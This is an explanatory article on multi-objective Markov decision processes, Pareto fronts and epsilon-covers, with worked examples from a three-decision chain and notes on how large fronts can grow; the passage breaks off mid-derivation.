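# Epsilon-covers of the Pareto front in multi-objective planning and reinforcement learning

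## What is a Markov decision process with several objectives, and what is its Pareto front?

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of sequential decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step, a controller observes the state of a system, takes an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a new state. Researchers have applied the model to robots, elevators, power systems and the treatment of patients. It also underlies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. In the standard version, the reward is a single number, and the controller aims to collect as much reward as possible over time.

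Many problems have more than one aim. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operator wants to generate power, supply farmers during the irrigation season and keep the lake from flooding its shores. Storing more water in spring helps the farmers but raises the flood risk, so no way of running the dam is best for all three aims. The best available trade-offs form the Pareto front, which can be exponentially large or infinite. An epsilon-cover is a shorter list that comes within a chosen tolerance, epsilon, of every trade-off on the front.

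### The model

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, build a finite Markov decision process from six parts:

- S, a finite set of states
- A, a finite set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a, s′), the expected immediate reward for that step
- μ, a probability distribution over starting states
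- γ, a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1

The discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts for about 35% of its full value. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the process runs forever. If the process is certain to stop, the modeller can leave out discounting by setting γ = 1.

A policy is a rule for acting, written π. Its value is the expected discounted total of the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on that the controller collects by following it:

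V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | π ]

With a single reward, these values rank all policies from worst to best. By a classical theorem, some optimal policy is always stationary and deterministic, meaning that it takes the same action whenever it is in a given state, regardless of what happened earlier. With several objectives, the values may no longer rank all policies, and stationary deterministic policies may not be enough.

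A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) differs from an ordinary one only in its reward R, which becomes a vector with one component for each of d objectives. The same formula then yields a value vector, V(π) = (V₁(π), …, V_d(π)). The objectives share their states, actions and transitions, so a policy produces a single stream of events that is scored on all d objectives. Conventions vary. For instance, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) minimises costs and uses the long-run average per step instead of a discounted sum. Reversing the signs turns costs into rewards, but the change from discounted to average reward matters more, for reasons given below.

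### Dominance and the front

Two value vectors often cannot be ranked, because each is better on some objective. They can be ranked when one is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. This is Pareto dominance:

V(π) ≻ V(π′) when Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every objective i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for at least one

The Pareto front of a class of policies Π consists of the achievable value vectors that no other achievable vector dominates:

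PF(Π) = { V(π) : π ∈ Π, and no π′ ∈ Π has V(π′) ≻ V(π) }

Roijers and colleagues define the front as a set of policies rather than a set of their value vectors. The difference is small, since one policy for each distinct vector is enough to represent the front. Whether a policy is on the front can depend on the starting distribution μ, so a modeller has to specify μ carefully.

A chain of three decisions shows the definitions at work. It is a small case of a construction in Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*. The controller passes through three states in a fixed order and in each one assigns a reward to one of two objectives. The rewards are 1, then 2, then 4. At the end the process pays 1 to both objectives and stops, with no discounting. (The final payment is an addition to the original chain. It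 keeps every component above zero, which will matter when tolerances are percentages.) There are eight ways to decide:

| Reward 1 goes to | Reward 2 goes to | Reward 4 goes to | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| second | second | second | (1, 8) |
| first | second | second | (2, 7) |
| second | first | second | (3, 6) |
| first | first | second | (4, 5) |
| second | second | first | (5, 4) |
| first | second | first | (6, 3) |
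| second | first | first | (7, 2) |
| first | first | first | (8, 1) |

The two components always add up to 9, so a gain on one objective is an equal loss on the other. No vector dominates another, so all eight are on the front. Each additional decision, with its reward doubled again, doubles the number of points on the front.

### When one policy is not enough

The whole list is needed when an engineer can't or shouldn't combine all the objectives into one reward at the outset and solve an ordinary problem. Combining them this way is called scalarisation. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" implies that it is always possible, since the hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Roijers and colleagues argue against this hypothesis and describe three situations in which scalarisation is impossible, impractical or unhelpful.

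Sometimes the weights are unknown at planning time. For example, a public transport system may have to balance travel time against pollution while buying pollution credits at a price that changes daily. If replanning the network every morning is too slow, the planner can compute, once, a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every price, and each day look up the policy for that day's price.

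In other cases the weights are hard to state. A new train line may speed up the commute but spoil a beautiful view, and the decision may lie with a committee whose members disagree. Weighing trade-offs in the abstract is harder than choosing among actual alternatives, so it makes sense to compute the alternatives first and then let people pick. Hayes and colleagues add that preferences may change, as when successive governments buy military equipment over fifteen years.

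In the remaining situation, a user may know the preference exactly, but it is not a weighted sum. Suppose the user judges the three-decision chain by the smaller of the two totals. The best policies are then those worth (4, 5) and (5, 4), which score 4. Applying the same rule to each reward as it arrives ranks all eight policies equally. Each of the first three rewards scores 0 because one objective gets nothing, and the final reward scores 1, so every policy scores 1 in total. Standard methods work backwards through the process by adding up rewards (the Bellman equation), but the smaller total is not generally the sum of the scores at each step. Such a user needs multi-objective methods, but only one policy from them. The reason to compute a set of policies is that preferences may be unknown or hard to state.

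There is some practical evidence that guessing a single reward can miss better policies. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study got acceptable results with one hand-built reward, but the later one tried several ways of combining the objectives and found policies that beat the published ones. An engineer who sees only one solution cannot know what was missed. However, this evidence comes from one device, and a more careful choice of reward might have found the same policies.

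### Weighted sums and the convex coverage set

The simplest scalarisation is a weighted sum. The user picks a weight vector w, with non-negative components that add up to 1, and scores each policy by

w · V(π) = w₁V₁(π) + … + w_dV_d(π)

Weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up gives the same score as weighting the totals. An engineer can therefore take the dot product of w with each reward vector as it arrives and pass the resulting scalar rewards to any single-objective solver. If all the weights are positive, the policy the solver returns is Pareto-optimal, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher score.

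A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for each weight vector w. For each w, the scalarised problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so by the classical theorem some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. A finite model has finitely many such policies, so it always has a finite convex coverage set.

A convex coverage set can be much smaller than the Pareto front. In the three-decision chain, (8, 1) is optimal when the weight on the first objective is above one half, and (1, 8) is optimal when it is below. At exactly one half, all eight policies tie at 4.5. The two extreme policies therefore form a convex coverage set, and a search over weights could return only those two, leaving out the six compromises between them.

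Whether that loss matters depends on the decision maker's preferences. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company choosing among three sites. Two sites each yield a different mineral, and the third yields some of both but less overall. The company may prefer the mixed site because it keeps two groups of clients partly satisfied. If that site's yield is low enough, it does not maximize any weighted sum of the objectives, even though neither of the other sites dominates it. A planner who can assume only that more of each objective is better therefore cannot safely discard any vector on the front.

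### Which policies are allowed

The definition of the front refers to a class of policies Π, and the choice of class changes the answer. Four kinds of policy matter here:

- A stationary deterministic policy fixes one action for each state.
- A deterministic policy with memory may also take the past into account, for example the time or the rewards so far.
- A randomised policy sets probabilities for the actions, and the controller draws one at each step.
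- A mixture draws one deterministic policy by lottery at the start and keeps to it until the end. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2009), in *Constructing stochastic mixture policies for episodic multiobjective reinforcement learning tasks*, studied this form for reinforcement learning.

Roijers and colleagues adapt a one-state example from D. J. White's 1982 work that shows how the front depends on the class of policies allowed. The three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and the process never ends. With γ = 0.9, the three stationary deterministic policies have values (30, 0), (0, 30) and (10, 10), and all of them are on the front of that class. A policy that alternates between the first two actions needs one bit of memory and has a value of about (15.8, 14.2), which is well above (10, 10) in both objectives. A larger class can therefore remove points from the front as well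 as add them. If the controller instead picks one of the first two actions at the start, with equal probability, and always takes it, the expected value is (15, 15). Other probabilities give every point on the line segment from (30, 0) to (0, 30).

Memory could replace much of the randomisation in that example because the same choice came up repeatedly, but it doesn't help when a choice comes up only once. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, give a process with one irrevocable choice at the start, after which one objective or the other collects all the reward. Deterministic policies, with or without memory, achieve only two points, while randomised policies achieve the whole segment between them. The segment contains uncountably many points, all Pareto-optimal.

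*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of all three steps, where the two objectives are the probabilities of reaching two sets of target states. Stationary deterministic policies achieve (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7) and (1, 0). A deterministic policy that acts differently on its first visit to one state achieves (1, 0.8), which dominates (0.7, 0.7) and (1, 0). Randomising that first choice gives (0.5, 0.9), halfway between (0, 1) and (1, 0.8).

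The three-decision chain behaves like the irrevocable choice. Each state occurs once and the path is fixed, so deterministic policies reach only eight points, even with memory. Randomised policies reach every point on the segment from (1, 8) to (8, 1).

By Kuhn's theorem, drawing an action at random at each step of a Markov decision process is as powerful as drawing a deterministic policy, possibly with memory, once at the start. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove that a mixture of at most d + 1 such policies achieves any achievable value vector, as long as every policy has a finite expected payoff. In their example, a commuter can cycle or wait for a train during a strike. No deterministic policy gets the commuter to work on time with probability above 90% and keeps the expected journey below 27 time units, but a mixture of "always wait for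 the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does both.

Under discounting, stationary randomised policies, which need no memory, can achieve every value vector that any policy can. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this by adding up, for any given policy, the expected discounted number of times that the controller takes each action in each state. The value vector depends only on these totals, and a stationary policy that draws each state's actions in proportion to them reproduces them exactly.

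*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) shows that policies for long-run average objectives can need both randomisation and finite memory. Luo and Pappas use only stationary policies, but they assume that under every stationary policy the system settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that, when policies may be randomised, the achievable value vectors of a discounted problem form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, provided that every state has some chance of being the starting state. Its corners are value vectors of stationary deterministic policies, and the Pareto front lies on its surface. The planner can therefore reach every point on the front by mixing neighbouring members of a convex coverage set. Roijers and colleagues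 conclude that the planner needs the full front only when policies must be deterministic and the preference might not be a weighted sum.

Randomised policies are unsuitable for some applications. A patient may object to a treatment chosen by coin toss, and *Divide and Conquer* (2024) makes the related point that medical decisions have to be interpretable. Delgrange and colleagues mention debugging, which is harder when behaviour is not reproducible, and product design, where all copies should be alike. For a reservoir, Hayes and colleagues rule out any policy with some chance of releasing the lake onto the town below, even if its average results are good.

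*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that a mixture delivers the intended balance only over many runs. In the three-decision chain, an even lottery between (1, 8) and (8, 1) has the expected value (4.5, 4.5), but every run is lopsided. An even lottery between (4, 5) and (5, 4) has the same expected value, and every run is nearly balanced. Someone who repeats the task daily may not care which lottery is used, but someone who gets one run, like a patient choosing a treatment, probably does. A Pareto front of expected values does not show this difference, so it suits people who repeat the task many times.

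### Two terms from complexity theory

Delgrange and colleagues show that deciding whether a stationary deterministic policy can meet a given target vector is NP-hard, even with two objectives. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. "Fast" means that the running time is at most polynomial in the size of the input, and nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

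A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, or FPTAS, is an algorithm that takes a problem and a tolerance epsilon and returns an answer within a factor of 1 + epsilon of the best. It runs in time polynomial in the input size and 1/epsilon. For a Pareto front, the answer is a set of policies, and the polynomial time bound usually treats the number of objectives as fixed. For example, the method of Chatterjee and colleagues for randomised policies takes time exponential in that number.

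## What is an epsilon-cover, and what does it guarantee to the person who chooses from it?

A Pareto front has no single best point, so an approximation scheme for it needs a definition of closeness for sets. An epsilon-cover of the front is a set Y of achievable value vectors, each with a policy that achieves it. For every vector x on the front, some member y of Y has to match x in all objectives at once, within a tolerance ε. There are two common ways to measure the tolerance:

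- Multiplicative: y covers x if (1 + ε)yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every objective i
- Additive: y covers x if yᵢ + ε ≥ xᵢ for every objective i

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis worked out the general theory of the multiplicative form in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* (2000). They called the set an ε-approximate Pareto curve, and other authors call it an "ε-Pareto set" or "ε-covering".

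The members of a cover don't have to be on the front. Any set of achievable vectors that contains the front covers it, as does the front itself, so one front has many covers of very different sizes. Diakonikolas and Yannakakis (2008), in *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems*, explain why small covers are useful. Someone planning a trip wants to look closely at a few routes and may compare them by criteria that are hard to put into a formula.

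### Both forms on the three-decision chain

At a multiplicative tolerance of 0.5, the pair {(3, 6), (6, 3)} covers all eight points on the chain's front, from (1, 8) to (8, 1). Multiplying (3, 6) by 1.5 gives (4.5, 9), which is at least as good in both objectives as (1, 8), (2, 7), (3, 6) and (4, 5). By symmetry, (6, 3) covers the other four. No single point is enough, because it would need at least 8/1.5 (about 5.3) in both objectives, and each point's components add up to only 9.

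At an additive tolerance of 1, the three points (2, 7), (5, 4) and (7, 2) cover all eight points. For example, adding 1 to both components of (5, 4) gives (6, 5), which covers (4, 5), (5, 4) and (6, 3). Two points are not enough, because each point covers at most itself and its two neighbours, so two could cover at most six of the eight.

Logarithms turn one form into the other. If all values are positive, then (1 + ε)yᵢ ≥ xᵢ is equivalent to

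log yᵢ + log(1 + ε) ≥ log xᵢ

A multiplicative cover with tolerance ε is an additive cover of the logarithms of the values, with tolerance log(1 + ε). This is useful in proofs, but a planner can't replace each reward with its logarithm, because the logarithm of an expected total is not the expected total of the logarithms.

Tolerances accumulate when someone shortens a list that is already approximate. If z covers y within ε and y covers x within δ, then z covers x within ε + δ in the additive form and within (1 + ε)(1 + δ) − 1 in the multiplicative form. Two multiplicative rounds of 10% give a tolerance of 21%.

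### Zeros, negative values and units

The multiplicative form requires positive values. Suppose a policy is worth −10 on some objective. With ε = 0.5, multiplying by 1 + ε = 1.5 gives −15, which is less than −10, so the policy does not cover itself. A policy worth 0 on an objective cannot cover any policy with a positive value there, however large ε is.

A zero can easily arise, as in an example from *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (Marinescu, Razak and Wilson, 2012). An oil prospector decides whether to run a seismic test and whether to drill, and wants a high payoff and little environmental damage. The Pareto-optimal policies have (payoff, damage) values of (22.5, 17.56), (20, 14.2), (11, 12.78) and, for doing nothing, (0, 0). When an objective is minimised, y covers x on that objective if yᵢ ≤ (1 + ε)xᵢ. A policy that causes any damage therefore cannot cover one that causes none,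 so doing nothing belongs to every multiplicative cover. Its payoff of 0 also prevents it from covering any of the others.

In a footnote, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis suggest using absolute values when objectives are not positive, but they do not develop the idea. A tolerance proportional to an objective's absolute value would still be zero when the objective is zero.

A modeller can make all values positive by adding a constant, but this changes the meaning of ε. Adding 100 to both objectives in the chain, for example, gives a front that runs from (101, 108) to (108, 101). The trade-offs are the same as before, but any one of the eight points now covers all the others at ε = 0.07. In a discounted process, adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value, so a change to the rewards that seems harmless can make a multiplicative guarantee almost meaningless. The guarantee is most meaningful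 when zero is a natural reference point, as it is for distance or energy use.

The additive form is unaffected by adding a constant to an objective, but it depends on the objective's units. If an engineer records travel time in minutes instead of hours, the same ε becomes 60 times stricter. The usual remedy is to set a separate tolerance for each objective, as in *Computing a Finite Size Representation of the Set of Approximate Solutions* (Schütze, Coello Coello and colleagues, 2008). Delgrange and colleagues set each tolerance to 1% or 0.1% of the difference between the highest and lowest achievable values of that objective, but a disastrous policy that nobody would use can widen this range and so loosen the tolerance.

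The multiplicative form also allows a separate tolerance for each objective. *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* (2019) studies covers that allow no loss on one objective and a loss of up to a factor of 1 + ε on each of the others.

### Stricter and looser definitions

*Divide and Conquer* presents IPRO, a learning algorithm that uses a two-sided distance. For each vector v on the front, the approximate front must contain some v′ that differs from v by at most τ in every objective, in either direction. On the chain, this is the same as additive coverage, because a gain on one objective always equals the loss on the other. The two definitions differ when a small loss on one objective comes with a large gain on another. Take a front with just two points, (10, 0) and (9, 50). At tolerance 1, (9, 50) is an additive cover by itself, since it is only 1 lower than (10, 0) on the first objective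 and higher on the second. The two-sided definition requires both points, because they differ by 50 on the second objective.

Every set that meets the two-sided definition is an additive cover, but it may contain more points than a chooser needs. The two-sided definition is better for someone who wants an accurate picture of the front's shape.

Delgrange and colleagues instead approximate the achievable region from inside and outside. Let P be the set of all points that some allowed policy matches or beats in every objective. Their ε-approximation is a pair of sets L and U with L ⊆ P ⊆ U. Points in L are known to be achievable, and points outside U are known not to be. Every point in P must be within ε of one or the other. The outer set shows where undiscovered trade-offs could still lie, which is useful if the computation stops early.

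This definition guarantees only that L covers the front within about 2ε, rather than ε. With a single objective, suppose L reaches up to 6 and U up to 8. Every point in between is within 1 of L or of the region outside U, so the pair is valid for ε = 1. Yet the true optimum could be 8, which is 2 above the best known policy. The same reasoning applies to several objectives.

A still looser requirement is accuracy for weighted sums only. For every weight vector w, some member y must satisfy (1 + ε) w · y ≥ w · x for all x on the front. *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) calls a set that meets this requirement a "convex approximation set". A convex coverage set, such as {(1, 8), (8, 1)} in the chain, meets it with ε = 0. But as an ordinary cover, this pair needs a tolerance of 3, because (1, 8) has only a quarter of the value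 of (4, 5) on the first objective. With ten decisions in the chain instead of three, the two extremes would need a tolerance of 511. Randomised mixtures of the two extremes would close this gap.

Weighted sums do better when the objectives are costs. Take any vector x of d positive costs, and let y minimise the weighted sum with weights proportional to 1/xᵢ. Then

y₁/x₁ + … + y_d/x_d ≤ d

No term is negative, so each cost in y is at most d times the corresponding cost in x. With two objectives, weighted sums therefore always come within a factor of 2. For rewards, we know only that the sum is at least d, so one huge term can make up for others near zero. *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2019) describes general approximation by weighted sums as much harder for maximisation. Diakonikolas and Yannakakis convert rewards into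 costs by taking reciprocals, which preserves multiplicative covers, but a weighted sum of reciprocals is not a weighted sum of the original objectives.

The table lists the smallest tolerance at which four sets approximate the chain's front under each definition. The tolerance for weighted sums is multiplicative.

| Set | Multiplicative cover | Additive cover | Weighted sums only |
|---|---|---|---|
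| (4, 5) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 8), (8, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 6), (6, 3) | 1/3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| (2, 7), (5, 4), (7, 2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/7 |

The three-point set is better than {(3, 6), (6, 3)} on the additive measure but worse on the multiplicative one. It leaves out (3, 6), and getting 2 instead of 3 is a loss of only 1, but that is a third of the value.

### A quantifier that changes the definition

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis define an approximate Pareto curve as a set of solutions such that no solution beats every member by a factor of 1 + ε or more in at least one objective, which may differ from member to member. So for every solution, some member comes within that factor in all objectives. This is the definition of a multiplicative cover, except in how it treats ratios of exactly 1 + ε.

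Chatterjee and colleagues adapted the definition to Markov decision processes in 2006, but their printed version has "for all" objectives where the original has "for some". It therefore requires only that no policy beats every member of the set by the factor in *every* objective. When values are positive, a set containing any single Pareto-optimal policy meets this requirement for every ε > 0, because no achievable policy is better in all objectives. In the chain, the set {(8, 1)} would qualify, although a user who cares about the second objective would get only 1 when 8 was achievable.

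The sentence after the formula gives the stronger condition, that some member "almost" dominates each Pareto-optimal policy. Despite the error in the formula, the paper's algorithm produces covers that meet this condition, because it relies on the methods of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis. But anyone who tests a program against the printed formula could accept a list that is useless to most people choosing from it.

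### What the chooser is guaranteed

Diakonikolas and Yannakakis describe the front as the set of optimal solutions for all utility functions that increase with the objectives, so a user with any such function can find an optimum on the full front. The guarantee for a cover needs one more assumption.

Let u(x) be the utility of value vector x to some user. Suppose that u never falls when an objective rises, and that it scales with its argument, so that u(cx) = c · u(x) for every c > 0. Let x* be the user's favourite vector on the front, and let y be a member that covers it. Then

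u(x*) ≤ u((1 + ε)y) = (1 + ε) u(y)

The inequality holds because (1 + ε)y is at least as good as x* in every objective, and the equality holds because multiplying every objective by 1 + ε multiplies u by the same factor. Dividing by 1 + ε shows that y gives the user at least 1/(1 + ε) of the optimal utility. The user's favourite member of the cover is at least as good as y, so it meets the same bound. With ε = 0.5 the user gets at least two thirds of the optimum, and with ε = 0.1 at least 90%. The planner does not need to know u, because the same cover works for every user of this kind.

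Weighted sums with non-negative weights satisfy both assumptions, and so does the smaller of the two totals. In the chain, a user who judges by the smaller total would score 4 with (4, 5) but gets only 3, three quarters of the optimum, from the cover {(3, 6), (6, 3)}. The smallest tolerance at which this pair is a cover is 1/3, and the theorem guarantees exactly three quarters of the optimum at that tolerance, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

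The guarantee also holds under a weaker scaling assumption, that u(cy) ≤ c · u(y) whenever c ≥ 1. Any non-negative concave utility (one with diminishing returns) satisfies this. If utility grows faster, the guarantee is weaker. For example, if a user's utility is the product of two totals, doubling both quadruples the utility, and the guaranteed fraction drops to 1/(1 + ε)², or four ninths at ε = 0.5.

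For additive covers, the corresponding assumption is that u is Lipschitz, meaning that it has a maximum rate of change. Suppose that changing every objective by at most δ never changes u by more than Lδ, for some constant L. Since adding ε to each component of y makes it at least as good as x*,

u(x*) ≤ u(y + ε) ≤ u(y) + Lε

The user loses at most Lε. If the user judges by the smaller of two totals, or by a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1, L is 1 and the loss is at most ε. This argument also works for zero and negative values.

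*Divide and Conquer* estimates this loss experimentally. Its "maximum utility loss" is the largest difference, across a set of simulated users, between the best utility on the front and the best utility on the list. Each user has a randomly generated, increasing piecewise-linear utility function, and the paper notes that this method of generating them favours risk-averse users. The measured loss depends on the users sampled, while the bound Lε holds for every increasing utility function with the same L.

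Both guarantees apply u to expected totals, not to the outcome of a single run. They cover only the objectives in the model, not features that the modeller left out. Schütze and colleagues observe that engineering designs with nearly the same objective values can otherwise differ greatly. They therefore try to represent all approximately optimal solutions, including some that a minimal cover would drop as redundant.

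### When the user has a threshold

Some users have a requirement that a policy either meets or fails. For example, a user of the chain might need at least 4 on both objectives, and assign utility 1 to policies that deliver this and 0 to the rest. This utility function never falls when an objective rises, but it jumps from 0 to 1, so it neither scales nor has a maximum rate of change. The policy worth (4, 5) has utility 1 for this user, but both policies in the cover {(3, 6), (6, 3)} fall short on one objective and have utility 0.

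Additive covers have the same weakness. The three-point cover (2, 7), (5, 4), (7, 2) happens to include a policy for this user. But someone who needs at least 3 on the first objective and 6 on the second can use only (3, 6), which is not in the cover.

A multiplicative cover still gives guarantees to a user who requires a positive minimum tᵢ on each objective. If some policy meets every minimum, some member of the cover reaches at least tᵢ/(1 + ε) on every objective. If some policy reaches at least (1 + ε)tᵢ on every objective, some member meets every minimum in full. If policies meet the minimums but none reaches that higher level on every objective, the cover may not include a policy that meets them. This may not matter to a user who picked 4 as a round number, but it would matter for a legal limit on flood risk.

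Reducing the tolerance helps only to a limited extent. Below 0.25, every multiplicative cover of the chain contains both (4, 5) and (5, 4), so a user who needs 4 on both objectives can meet that requirement, but calculating the 0.25 requires knowing the front. If policies may be randomised, the front is a line segment, and any finite list misses almost all of its points. For each missing point, there is a pair of thresholds that only that point meets.

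A user with a hard requirement should therefore give it to the planner as a constraint before the computation starts. If only one objective has a hard limit, a cover that is exact in that objective also works. The member that covers the user's favourite policy is at least as good on the limited objective, so it meets the limit too, and it is within the tolerance of that policy on every other objective.

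### Where the idea came from

Multiplicative covers go back to Pierre Hansen's work, published around 1980, on bicriterion paths, which are routes through a network that trade off two costs, such as time and money. Hansen extended Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to two criteria and turned the result into an approximation scheme. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) calls this work pioneering. Diakonikolas and Yannakakis also credit Warburton, who, like Hansen, built approximate fronts for shortest paths in polynomial time. Schütze and colleagues trace a related notion in optimisation theory, ε-efficiency, to 1984. A single solution is ε-efficient if no other solution beats it by more than ε.

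Papadimitriou and Yannakakis started from a practical question about the early web. A user wants to retrieve records from several sites that differ in price, delay and quality, and has to decide which to query. Computer scientists had usually handled such problems by limiting all objectives but one and optimising the remaining one. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that small covers exist for a very broad class of problems and identify exactly when an algorithm can construct them efficiently.

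The additive and multiplicative forms also became common in evolutionary optimisation, where a program improves a population of candidate solutions by random variation and selection. The program keeps an archive of the best candidates so far, which can grow without limit or lose good solutions. Laumanns, Thiele and colleagues (2002), in *Combining convergence and diversity in evolutionary multiobjective optimization*, used epsilon-dominance, the relation "y covers x", to control the archive. In the simplest version, a new candidate enters only if no archived solution covers it. This keeps the archive small, but it still covers everything the search has found.

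Chatterjee and colleagues then applied covers to Markov decision processes with randomised policies. Marinescu and colleagues used them for influence diagrams, which are graphical models of decisions under uncertainty. Perny and colleagues adapted them to users who want a fair balance between objectives.

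## Why can the full Pareto front be infeasible to compute, and when is it not?

A program that lists the full Pareto front needs at least enough time to write the list down, and the list can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. To see this, extend the three-decision chain to N decisions. The rewards are now 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(N−1), and the final payment of 1 to both objectives stays the same. Every whole number k from 0 to 2^N − 1 is the sum of some of these rewards in exactly one way, given by its binary digits. The controller can therefore give the first objective any such total, and the value vectors are

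(1 + k, 2^N − k), for k = 0, 1, …, 2^N − 1

As in the short chain, the two components have a constant sum, so all 2^N vectors are on the deterministic front. With N = 60, the model's description fits on a page, but a computer printing a billion vectors per second would need more than 36 years to print the front.

The construction comes from Hansen's work on bicriterion paths, and Perny and colleagues adapted it to Markov decision processes. A better algorithm would not help, because the front itself has too many points to list. This difficulty is separate from the NP-hardness of meeting a single target, which requires finding only one policy.

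### When the front is short

Mandow, Perez-de-la-Cruz and Pozas (2021), in *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision*, give four conditions that together limit the length of the deterministic front:

- Every episode ends after at most d steps.
- Every component of every reward is a whole number between r_min and r_max.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- There is no discounting (γ = 1).

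Under these conditions, the front has at most (Rd + 1)^(q−1) points, where q is the number of objectives and R = r_max − r_min.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose every episode lasts exactly d steps. (Shorter episodes can be padded with zero-reward steps if 0 is an allowed reward.) Each component of a value vector is then a sum of d whole numbers between r_min and r_max, so it is one of the Rd + 1 whole numbers from d·r_min to d·r_max. The first q − 1 components therefore have at most (Rd + 1)^(q−1) combinations. If several vectors agree on those components, the one with the highest last component dominates the others, so each combination contributes at most one point to the front.

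The number of policies can still grow exponentially. If we make every reward in the chain 1 instead of doubling it, and omit the final reward, d decisions allow 2^d policies. But the value vector depends only on how many rewards go to each objective, so the front is (d, 0), (d − 1, 1), …, (0, d). It has d + 1 points, which equals the bound for R = 1 and q = 2.

A short front of this kind is also easy to compute. A program works backwards from the end and, at each step, stores the non-dominated totals that the controller can still collect from each state. The bound applies to each of these lists, so the calculation takes polynomial time if q is fixed and the rewards are small numbers.

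Both provisos matter. With 20 steps and rewards of 0 or 1, the bound is 21 points for two objectives and 441 for three, but more than 4 million for six. The bound also depends on the size of the rewards, not on how many digits they take to write. The doubling chain meets all four conditions for any particular N, but its R is 2^(N−1), so the bound is larger than 2^N and does not rule out an exponentially large front.

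### Dropping the conditions

Mandow and colleagues show that the front can grow exponentially with d when any one of the conditions on rewards, randomness or discounting fails. The doubling chain is an example with large rewards. Fractional rewards can have the same effect even when none is above 1. If the rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, every choice of assignments gives a different pair of totals, because multiplying every reward by 2^d gives the same whole numbers as in the doubling chain.

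Discounting produces such fractions from ordinary rewards. In the chain in which every reward is 1, setting γ = 1/2 discounts the rewards to 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. With three decisions, the return for the first objective can be any multiple of 0.25 from 0 to 1.75, and the return for the second is 1.75 minus the first, so all eight vectors are on the front.

Setting γ = 1/2 keeps the arithmetic simple, but any rational γ strictly between 0 and 1 works. For example, if two different policies had the same total for the first objective at γ = 0.9, then 0.9 would be a root of a nonzero polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. The only possible rational roots of such a polynomial are 0, 1 and −1, so the 2^d totals are all different. They all lie between 0 and 10, however large d is, so a long chain's front has a huge number of points packed closely together.

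Randomness can have the same effect without discounting. Suppose the process stops with probability 1/2 after each reward of 1. The controller then has a 1/2 chance of reaching the second reward, a 1/4 chance of reaching the third, and so on, so the expected totals are the same as in the discounted chain.

This also happens in less artificial problems. Deep Sea Treasure is a standard test in which a submarine trades travel time against the value of the treasure it reaches. It meets all four conditions, and its front has ten points. When Mandow and colleagues made the submarine's moves slightly random, the front had 34,243 points, even in a version with only six of the ten columns.

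### An infinite front from a single state

If episodes can go on forever, a finite model can have an infinite front. One example has a single state, two actions with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and discount factor γ = 1/2. A deterministic policy with memory can follow any infinite sequence of the two actions. If we write 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, the sequence gives the binary digits of a number x between 0 and 2, and the policy's value is (x, 2 − x). Every number in that range has a binary expansion, so the front is the whole line segment from (0, 2) to (2, 0). Mandow and colleagues give an equivalent version without discounting, in which the process stops with probability 1/2 after each step.

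The policy is deterministic, but it must depend on how many steps have passed, and for most values of x the sequence never settles into a repeating pattern. A controller with a fixed, finite memory eventually repeats, so it can only produce rational values of x, which still leaves infinitely many points. Only the class of stationary deterministic policies always has a finite front, and here it contains just two policies, worth (2, 0) and (0, 2).

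The segment also has no gaps for any γ above 1/2. To reach a target x, the controller takes the first action whenever the amount still missing is at least the current discounted reward, and otherwise takes the second. This works when γ is at least 1/2, because the later rewards are then large enough to make up what is missing. In White's example, where γ = 0.9, deterministic policies with memory can therefore reach every point on the segment between (30, 0) and (0, 30).

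### Describing an infinite front by its corners

An infinite front may still have a short description. If policies can be randomised, the front of the N-decision chain is the line segment from (1, 2^N) to (2^N, 1), which has uncountably many points but is determined by its two endpoints.

The general reason lies in the discounted visit counts that Chatterjee and colleagues used. Write x(s, a) for the count of action a in state s. These counts are non-negative, and for every state s they satisfy

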